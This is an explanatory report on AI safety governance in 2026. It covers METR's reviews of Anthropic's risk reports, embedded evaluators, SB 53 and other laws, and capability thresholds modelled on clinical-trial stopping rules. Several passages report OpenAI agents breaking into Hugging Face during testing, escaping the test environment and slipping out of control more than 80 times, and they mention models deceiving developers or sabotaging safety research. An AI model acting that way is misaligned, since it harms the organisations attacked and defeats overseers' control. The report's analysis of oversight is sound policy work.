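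METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But Anthropic had followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, and a follow-up of this kind can correct errors only in the direction that suits the company. If any of the other eleven had also misread the question, nobody would have found out.

METR also found that Anthropic's argument had gaps. Anthropic had overlooked how far AI could speed up research without fully automating it. It had also treated AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields, such as weapons research, which METR thought was probably right but wanted to see argued.

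METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. METR wrote that without such outside evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Evidence from public use can't justify a release, because it only exists afterwards. Anthropic's judgement seems to have been correct, but the Risk Report alone did not give readers enough evidence to tell whether it was well founded.

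### What Anthropic changed

METR expected Anthropic to make two corrections. Anthropic would acknowledge that one of the five people it had contacted didn't answer, and that it had counted this as a "no". It would also add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools, because the survey had asked only about modest improvements. METR published its review both with and without these corrections, so readers can see what changed because of its criticism.

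No decision changed as a result. Opus 4.6 was already publicly available, and neither correction affected the model, its safeguards or the finding that it was below the threshold. By then Anthropic also had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

The review may also have had indirect effects. METR had recommended tracking indicators that would give earlier notice of faster progress, and Anthropic's private August report contained some, but Anthropic would have needed such figures anyway because its new threshold depended on the pace of progress. Anthropic also gave the Trust its powers over outside reviews two days after METR delivered its final drafts, though the timing may be a coincidence.

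The dates also support the companies' case for making these decisions themselves. METR started its official review on 6 March and delivered it on 27 April. If Anthropic had needed METR's approval first, it would have held back a model for more than seven weeks, even though METR ultimately agreed that the risk was very low. METR could have done a faster review, but it would have had less time to find the problems with the survey.

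### More access, but less published evidence

METR has since gained much better access to Anthropic, while Anthropic has removed much more from what METR publishes.

| METR's review | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, in the February report | The public report, a private supplement and answers to questions | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
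| Misalignment, in the August report | The internal version of the report | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Acceleration, August to October | Internal data and about fifteen interviews, over eleven weeks | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In an early review in 2025, METR's reviewers had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of their questions in good faith, and their methods would not have been reliable if the company had been trying to deceive them. Anthropic (2025) let them read all the text it had redacted from that year's public pilot report and asked them whether the redactions were appropriate. In March 2026, it again shared an unredacted version for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

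Reviewers' access could still be quite narrow in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it asked for no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. Even an unused veto can influence a review, because reviewers who know about it may soften a criticism beforehand, although there is no sign that these reviewers did.

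Anthropic announced better terms that month. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it gave six METR employees company equipment and desks in its offices. Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian article, reports that their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic gave up its veto and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

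METR's November assessment of acceleration shows how much evidence a company can still withhold from readers. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment, a broader right than the one it described in October. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence behind them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But METR and Anthropic researchers both thought that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's interpretation where an independent one would have been most useful.

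Inside access doesn't always lead to so much secrecy. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the evaluators study the dangers of AI agents working inside the companies. Apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the difference. A competitor gains little from learning how another company's agents misbehave, but would gain a lot from learning how that company doubled the speed of its research. Secrecy is therefore likely to be greatest for the AI research threshold.

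### How independent is METR?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR had about 35 employees in September 2026, while Anthropic had thousands. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar friendships would have to withdraw from an audit.

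Gyges also questions METR's finances. METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a great deal. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used the access Anthropic gave it for the November assessment mostly to analyse data. METR also received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by the foundation Coefficient Giving. The foundation's main donors have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Karnofsky, now works at the company. Gyges suspects that the foundation always meant the money for METR, but admits to having no proof.

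METR's published work is better than this criticism suggests. In May, METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and in November it found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed a threshold the company had publicly said it was below. A captured reviewer would have little reason to publish either finding. But both times METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, the conclusion that matters most to Anthropic's business. Outsiders also can't fully check the evidence for the November finding.

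Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't remove them. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. It can embarrass the company by publishing a critical report, but it can't stop a training run or a release.

Other proposals are meant to give evaluators more influence. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Williams, Freund et al.) recommends continuous access, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and a clear way to raise urgent concerns. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on development decisions.

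OpenAI has gone less far than Anthropic. On 16 November, it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that the agreements don't give them the same access as employees, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of pledges that AI companies signed in 2026. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from Altman's stronger promise.

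### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

Outsiders can find it hard even to learn who assesses risks inside a company. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. This reportedly happened at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and the company reportedly saw it as streamlining before selling shares to the public.

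OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (2026) for *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The spokesperson said OpenAI's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

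Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now take responsibility for separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree mainly about whether this arrangement still counts as a preparedness team.

The arrangement matters more than the name. Constantin worries that no single team now oversees every subject, so a danger that involves two of them could go unnoticed. The Hugging Face break-in was partly such a case, since it depended on both the model's hacking ability and its willingness to leave the test environment. OpenAI can reply that Jain oversees all three subjects. It also recognised the danger from Astra about a week after the reported change, which suggests that at least its cybersecurity work was still functioning. But it did not publicly name Jain as the person in charge of this work until a reporter's story forced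 it to respond. The leaders of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its board can presumably find out how well the new arrangement works, but the public has only a newspaper report and a denial to judge by.

### The case for secrecy, and Cotra's answer

Companies have a serious argument for keeping some of their evidence private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic described its redactions in November as removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Accelerating them would harm Anthropic's business and could also harm the public. If Anthropic published a method that had doubled the pace of its research, it might speed up the race it says it wants to slow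 down.

The companies also have a case for making the final decision. Their staff work with the models every day and can act within hours, while an outsider needs weeks to understand the evidence. Outside evaluators also have gaps in their knowledge. METR did not review the parts of the February report about chemical and biological weapons, and it says that it lacks expertise in weapons and cybersecurity. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's new arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Anthropic has since brought in SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, among others.

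Anthropic's solution is to show evaluators the private evidence and let them publish their conclusions. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but they wouldn't have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions.

She gives three reasons. Companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing methods privately is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry could also contribute, and they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company staff from moving fast. Finally, readers could tell which evaluators were competent, so it would be harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

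Cotra also doubts that evaluators can verify much yet, because the companies' claims about safety are too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather have evaluators investigate the risks as scientists and produce new evidence. Apollo Research wants evaluators to concentrate on checking whether developers' claims are true. That could work well for a precise claim, such as that monitors watch every training run that uses tools, but a company that calls severe misalignment "very unlikely" would first have to say what evidence would disprove the claim.

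Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to leave out some trade secrets. For example, METR did not publish its prompts or code after investigating the Hugging Face break-in, although she thinks a careful reader of that investigation could interpret it about as well as she could. The argument for secrecy is much stronger for some evidence than for other kinds. The most damaging details in METR's review of the February report were the wording of a staff survey and its answer options, which would hardly help a competitor train a better model. Anthropic allowed METR to publish them, so anyone can now judge whether the survey was fair.

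The evidence behind the November assessment is more sensitive, and Anthropic has refused to show it even to legislators. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British parliamentary committee on business and trade, wrote to the company to ask about the basis for the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

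## Does the law turn a company's own thresholds into duties?

Until 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework risked little more than criticism. A California law that took effect that January lets the state fine the largest AI developers for not following the frameworks they publish. New York has passed a similar law, and the European Union has a code of practice that goes further. All three leave companies to write their own capability thresholds and to make the first decision about whether a model has reached them.

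### What California's SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) puts its main duties on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses its risk thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of models it uses only internally. The law doesn't set those thresholds or any minimum safeguards itself.

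SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Faster AI research is not on the list, so the research threshold that Anthropic told prospective shareholders it had met falls outside the law unless the acceleration leads to one of the listed harms.

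Lawmakers were much more exact about which companies the law covers than about which models are dangerous. When the state's Department of Technology recommends updates to the definitions, it must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered. Lawmakers set no similar requirement for the thresholds in a company's framework.

A company may amend its framework at any time, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this would let a company loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and publish its justification almost a month later. It couldn't easily hide the change, though, because with each new model it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the other steps it took under the framework.

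Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For the smallest company with these duties, the maximum is about 17 hours of revenue. The law doesn't specify whether releasing a model without a promised safeguard counts as one violation or as a new one every day.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. A company has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. That defence doesn't cover breaking the framework itself, so a company that sincerely misread its own rules could still have to pay a penalty.

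The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a breach of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. An engineer who can't name a broken rule could therefore still report a danger to the attorney general, which partly fills a gap in the companies' internal reporting channels.

### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that version, the attorney general could have challenged a release even if the company had followed its own framework. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's law.

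The European code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to define risk tiers for each severe risk. The tiers must be measurable, refer to what a model can do, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company also agrees to go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, after allowing a safety margin.

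| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the thresholds? | The company | The company | The company, but they must be measurable |
| Who decides that a model has met one? | The company | The company | The company, though the European Commission can evaluate the model and disagree |
| What happens if the company amends its framework? | It publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days | Much the same as in California | It sends the new version and its reasons to the Commission's AI Office within five working days |
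| Who enforces it? | The attorney general | The attorney general, with a new state office that receives reports | The Commission, under the AI Act |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties under the Act since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

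The difference in penalties grows with a company's turnover. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a European fine of €300 million, but only $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, while SB 53 gives the attorney general no comparable power.

The European approach is less open to the public than California's. A signatory must show its framework to the AI Office but often needs to publish only a summary. California requires companies to publish the framework itself, though they may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

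### Why a precise promise binds more tightly

Suppose a company's framework promises that outside testers will spend 500 hours attacking a model's safeguards before release, but the company releases the model after 300. It has broken SB 53, and the attorney general could prove it from the testers' timesheets. If the framework had promised only "appropriate" testing, releasing the model after 300 hours would almost certainly not have broken the law, and releasing it after 30 might not have either.

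A lawyer advising the first company would tell it to delete the number. The fine is small, but a lawsuit brings unwelcome publicity and forces a company to hand over documents. A law that makes companies keep their promises therefore gives them a reason to make fewer promises or word them more vaguely.

There is little evidence yet of how strong this effect is. Frameworks were already vague when Stelling and colleagues scored them in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so the law can't have caused the vagueness they found, though it may discourage companies from correcting it. The European requirement for measurable tiers encourages precision, because a signatory that writes a vague tier risks falling short of the code for that reason alone.

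SB 53 has the most force where a framework sets out a procedure. If a company promises that a named committee will review every model, and the committee doesn't meet, the company has broken the law. But if, under the framework, a threshold is met when the company's leaders judge that it is, the company complies as long as they make that judgement. To challenge OpenAI's release of Astra, for example, the attorney general would probably have to show that OpenAI's leaders had never actually judged the safeguards sufficient, rather than that their judgement was wrong.

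### Anthropic's separate compliance framework

Anthropic sets out its legal duties in a separate document from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It published that document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It said the scaling policy would remain its voluntary account of what good practice should be, even where that differs from what the law requires.

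There are two documents partly because they cover different dangers. GovAI notes that version 3.0 of the scaling policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations. SB 53 covers all of these, so the scaling policy alone would no longer satisfy the law.

Keeping the documents separate also lets Anthropic set ambitious goals without risking a fine whenever it misses one. If every goal in its Roadmap were legally binding, it would probably set easier ones. But the same arrangement lets a company put its boldest promises in the document that the state is least likely to enforce. Anthropic's legal obligations, as opposed to its intentions, are in the less famous of the two documents.

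SB 53 may still apply to Anthropic's scaling policy. The law defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and an attorney general could argue that the scaling policy fits that description. The law's ban on misleading statements also applies to anything Anthropic publishes about how it manages these risks, including the scaling policy.

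Even if the scaling policy had been the legally binding document in February 2026, SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. Anthropic would have had 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, and it published both immediately.

### Did OpenAI break its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex?

SB 53 faced its first public test five weeks after it took effect, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework and therefore the law. As Nolan reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026), the group argued that the framework requires safeguards against misalignment at this level, such as the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging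 safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

OpenAI's defence was that its framework didn't require the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. It did not argue that it had them. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI was monitoring internal use of its models only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate protection against the risks of internal deployment.

In a note in the system card, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any internally used model with High cyber ability needed these safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant that the safeguards are necessary when that ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

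Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. That criticism is fair, since SB 53 makes it easy to amend a framework.

OpenAI's reading also leaves open whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test or threshold for this, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The system card reports mixed results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work. But Irregular, a security company, found that the model could not solve any of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

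OpenAI handled uncertainty about the model's cybersecurity ability and its long-range autonomy differently. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but it applied the safeguards against misuse because it couldn't rule this out. It couldn't measure long-range autonomy well either, but there it relied on having no evidence that the model had the ability. If OpenAI had applied the same precaution to both, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

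A court might have found the dispute hard to resolve. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but a safety framework is not a contract. The California Legislature said that SB 53 should be read liberally but did not say how to read a company's framework. If courts accept a company's later explanation of what its framework meant, a company that drafted ambiguously will have a good defence.

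The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty or lawsuit over the release appears to have followed by early December. OpenAI promised to clarify the disputed wording in future versions of the framework, but the April 2025 version still seems to be current. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

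### The attack that SB 53 did not cover

Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to meet the framework's definition of Critical in cybersecurity, and the Midas Project's founder thought a plain reading supported this. Their reading had no legal effect because OpenAI decides whether a model is Critical under its framework, and SB 53 requires only that it follow the framework.

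OpenAI did not have to report the attack under SB 53 either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The law's definition of a critical safety incident generally requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, so breaking into another company's computers and stealing data is not enough on its own. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

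In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models that are still in training or under evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The legal trigger would be the model's conduct, so the company wouldn't first have to decide how capable the model is. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, when it was unclear whether lawmakers could still act on it.

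### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The state brought the case under its unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which are both much older and more general than SB 53. The first page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites those two laws and does not cite SB 53.

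Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework seems to play a supporting role at most. In the introduction, Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but he doesn't name the framework or claim that a model crossed one of its thresholds. He uses these alleged breaches as evidence that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading. The framework could still become more important, because California's unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other laws, which could include SB 53.

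The older laws have two advantages for the state. A court can order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, whereas SB 53 provides only for a fine when a company breaks its framework. Bonta can also argue that OpenAI endangered the public regardless of what it had promised, so vague drafting in its framework protects it much less. But a court will decide what OpenAI should have done only long after the attack. In Kaplow's terms, public nuisance is a standard, and developers can't plan for it as they could for a rule.

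Bonta also complains that OpenAI thwarted his investigation, answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If subpoenas produce so little evidence, the state would find it hard to prove that a company's leaders had misjudged a threshold.

### Who would set the triggers under Amodei's proposals?

Two weeks after California sued OpenAI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed taking some of these decisions away from companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry.

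Under the testing principle, the government rather than the company would decide whether a model's risk to the public was unacceptable. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the most advanced models, and the government could block a release, or even training and use inside a company, if the risk was too high. Stanton reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) that Amodei wants a well-defined process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Amodei also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because a single company that defects can endanger everyone.

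"Unacceptable" is no more precise than the words in the companies' frameworks. An official would have to weigh much the same evidence as a chief executive does now. The official wouldn't lose revenue from a delay, but might be biased toward delay, since the public would blame the agency for a disaster and rarely notice the benefits lost when it wrongly blocked a model.

To control the pace of the industry, Amodei had considered limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, he now prefers capability thresholds run by a qualified agency, which would block models whose safety and security measures didn't match their abilities. Unlike a limit on computing power, this would reward a company for making a model safer. But computing power is fairly easy to measure, and an agency using capability thresholds would face the same measurement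 problems that Anthropic has had since 2023.

The speed limit is closer to a fixed rule. Amodei suggests that a new model with "significantly greater capabilities" might have to wait before a company can use it to improve later models. Anthropic already does this voluntarily, waiting 14 days after training each model. Its rule is more exact than the proposed law because it applies to every model, so nobody has to decide whether a model's capabilities are significantly greater.

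Even Anthropic has found it difficult to turn such ideas into a statute. In October, someone leaked a draft federal bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the draft left out some of Amodei's ideas because Anthropic was still working out whether they could become legal text. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) took the weaker draft as a sign that Anthropic would accept a poor compromise.

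In his November essay, Amodei insists that a federal law should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that following it shouldn't protect a company from being sued for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points. Without that protection, companies would gain less from writing vague frameworks, since a company that had followed a weak framework could still have to show a court that it took reasonable care.

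OpenAI's leaders published their own essay on the same day. Parekh reports that they want shared limits on AI capabilities that rise only as developers prove their safeguards work, but that they propose no government role or enforcement. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

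## Can a trigger leave room for judgement and still bind?

Medical researchers have combined fixed rules with judgement in clinical trials since the 1960s. Before a large trial starts, they write down how strong the results must be to end it early. A board of outside experts then monitors the results and may depart from the rule, but must give reasons. An AI company could design a trigger similarly, fixing the parts that outsiders can check and leaving the rest to judgement.

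### How a clinical trial stops early

Suppose researchers plan to give a new drug to half of 1,024 patients and an old one to the other half. They check the results after each quarter of the patients so that, if the new drug is much better, they can stop giving people the old one sooner. But early results vary a lot by chance. If the researchers declared success whenever an ordinary 5 percent significance test came out positive, a new drug no better than the old one would have about a 13 percent chance of passing at one of the four checks.

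The O'Brien-Fleming boundaries prevent this by requiring much stronger evidence at the start. At each look, the researchers calculate *z*, the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error (roughly, how much the difference would vary by chance). *Statistical considerations for stopping systemic lupus erythematosus clinical trials earlier* (Lew, Liang and Doros, 2015) covers three interim looks and a final one, and gives the cutoff for *z* at look *k* as 2.024 × √(4/*k*).

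| Look | Patients so far | *z* needed to stop | Chance that a drug with no advantage gets this far from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 4.048 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 2 | 512 | 2.862 | 1 in 240 |
| 3 | 768 | 2.337 | 1 in 50 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 2.024 | 1 in 23 |

The overall chance of a false positive stays at 5 percent, and the trial needs only 24 more patients than one with a single test at the end. If 65 percent of patients recover on the new drug and 50 percent on the old one, *z* is about 2.4 at the first look. That would pass an ordinary test, which requires 1.96, but it is well below 4.048, so the trial continues. If the gap is the same at the second look, *z* is about 3.4 and the trial can stop.

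*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a Brazilian trial of removing blood clots after a stroke, which used a less strict boundary for stopping early. The results crossed that boundary at the first interim analysis, with data from 174 of a planned 690 patients, and the researchers stopped enrolling. The estimated benefit hardly changed when they added the 47 patients who had joined in the meantime.

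Crossing a boundary doesn't end a trial automatically. According to 2006 guidance from the FDA, the American drugs regulator, the board will usually recommend stopping but is "not obligated to do so". It might continue if, for example, a drug is clearly effective but also shows signs of a new side effect. Board members interviewed for *You have to keep your nerve on a DMC* also gave the need for evidence strong enough to change what doctors do as a reason to continue.

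Boards have more freedom to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. If a board stops a trial for benefit before the boundary, the researchers lose control of the false-positive rate. The FDA accepts weaker proof of harm than of benefit. *Evaluating pharmacological THRomboprophylaxis in Individuals undergoing superficial endoVEnous treatment*, the protocol for a British trial of drugs to prevent blood clots, sets a non-binding statistical boundary for stopping if the drugs seem useless, but lets the board recommend stopping for harm on its judgement alone.

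A stopping boundary that the board can override still constrains the board, because everyone knows beforehand which result would normally end the trial. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft revision of earlier guidance, recommends that the board agree to its written rules before anyone analyses interim results, and that it record the reasons for its recommendations.

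### Where the comparison with AI fails

The company running a trial usually appoints the monitoring board and makes the final decision, so formally the board has no more power than an AI company's safety committee. Its influence comes from how the trial is set up and regulated. Members should have no financial stake in the result and no other role in the trial. Normally only they and a statistician see how the two groups compare while the trial is running, so the company can't adjust its plans to suit the results. The company also needs the FDA's approval to sell the drug, and the FDA can ask for the board's records. AI companies see their own test results first, and most can release a model without a regulator's approval.

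Trials also have an agreed outcome measure, such as death or disability after 90 days. AI evaluations measure substitutes for the harm, and experts disagree about how good the substitutes are. For example, a more carefully chosen cutoff would not have settled whether Anthropic had crossed its research threshold, because METR's estimate depended so much on the method.

A company that borrowed the boundaries would also have to apply them to the claim that a model is safe. O'Brien-Fleming boundaries make it hard to declare early that a drug works. If a company applied them to the claim that a model is dangerous, it would need the most proof of danger when it knew least. Repeated testing also raises the risk of wrongly clearing a model. If a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 5 percent of the time, a company that runs four independent tests and relies on the most reassuring one will wrongly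 clear the model about 19 percent of the time.

### Safeguards stay on until the company rules out the threshold

To limit discretion, a framework can state that safeguards apply by default when the company is unsure whether a model has reached the threshold, as in the policy that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4. The company then can't treat its own uncertainty as evidence that the model is safe.

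Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, proposes extending the default to development as well as release. He wants companies to commit to not scaling or deploying a model further until they have a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. His sample clause applies when a model is "plausibly capable of" a listed ability, so it can take effect before the company concludes that the model has that ability.

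The company can avoid this default by deciding that weak evidence is enough to rule out the threshold. Pistillo concedes that today's safety cases are best guesses, unlike the quantified guarantees of aviation or nuclear power. A stricter version would define "ruled out" numerically where a good test exists and require an outsider's agreement elsewhere.

### Warning marks below the threshold

A default doesn't help much if the safeguards aren't ready. According to a passage quoted by Stelling and colleagues, G42 requires its safeguards to reach the necessary level before a model reaches the corresponding threshold.

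The company then needs a way to tell that a threshold is close. Pistillo suggests testing for "precursory capabilities", skills a model would need before it could do the dangerous thing. For example, a model that can't work out why a laboratory procedure failed probably can't guide a novice through making a weapon. If the skill is necessary, a model without it is still below the threshold and would move closer by gaining it. Pistillo wants standards bodies to write the list of skills and companies to adopt it by reference, so that no company could quietly redefine its own warning signs.

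He acknowledges the objection that experts may never agree on such a list, or may agree too late, since an international standard usually takes about three years. He replies that they could start with the skills they do agree on, in a faster industry group, and leave the rest to the standards bodies. A harder problem is that a model might reach the dangerous ability by a route the experts didn't foresee, so lacking a listed skill wouldn't show that it lacks the ability.

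A company can also weaken a warning mark by requiring little more than extra tests when a model reaches it, as Anthropic did with its autonomy checkpoint in 2024. The mark needs a consequence of its own, such as a deadline for having the safeguards working.

### Tests registered before training

A company that registers its tests and pass marks before training commits to what evidence it will use, so it can't later choose whichever test makes the finished model look safe. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, warns that decisions may become "more ad hoc" without thresholds set in advance. But it leaves open how a company should determine that a model has crossed a threshold.

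*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for medical trial protocols, offers a format that could help. It asks researchers to state their stopping rules, who will see the interim results and who will make the final decision. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) sets a similar standard for AI companies. It proposes grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, including transparency. A very transparent framework would describe its procedures, including the pass marks, in enough detail for an outsider to carry them out.

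The company should be able to replace a bad test, as OpenAI did when it distrusted Astra's perfect benchmark score. Under this design, the company would publish its reasons and the new pass mark before running the replacement. It could still register tests that it expects every model to pass, or give the same vague reason for every change. But outsiders could see the tests in advance and count how often the changes made release easier.

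### A signature the chief executive doesn't control

Someone still has to judge whether the reasons for a departure are good. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the researcher Jonas Schuett has argued that AI developers need an internal audit function because the expense of pausing gives them a strong incentive to comply only superficially. The grading rubric also favours separating the people who oversee a framework from those who implement it, and protecting the implementers from interference, for example by the product team.

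A company can fix this part of the trigger by requiring the signature of someone who doesn't report to the chief executive. Then the person who wants to launch a product can't be the only judge of whether it is safe. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group wouldn't qualify, because the chief executive can bypass it.

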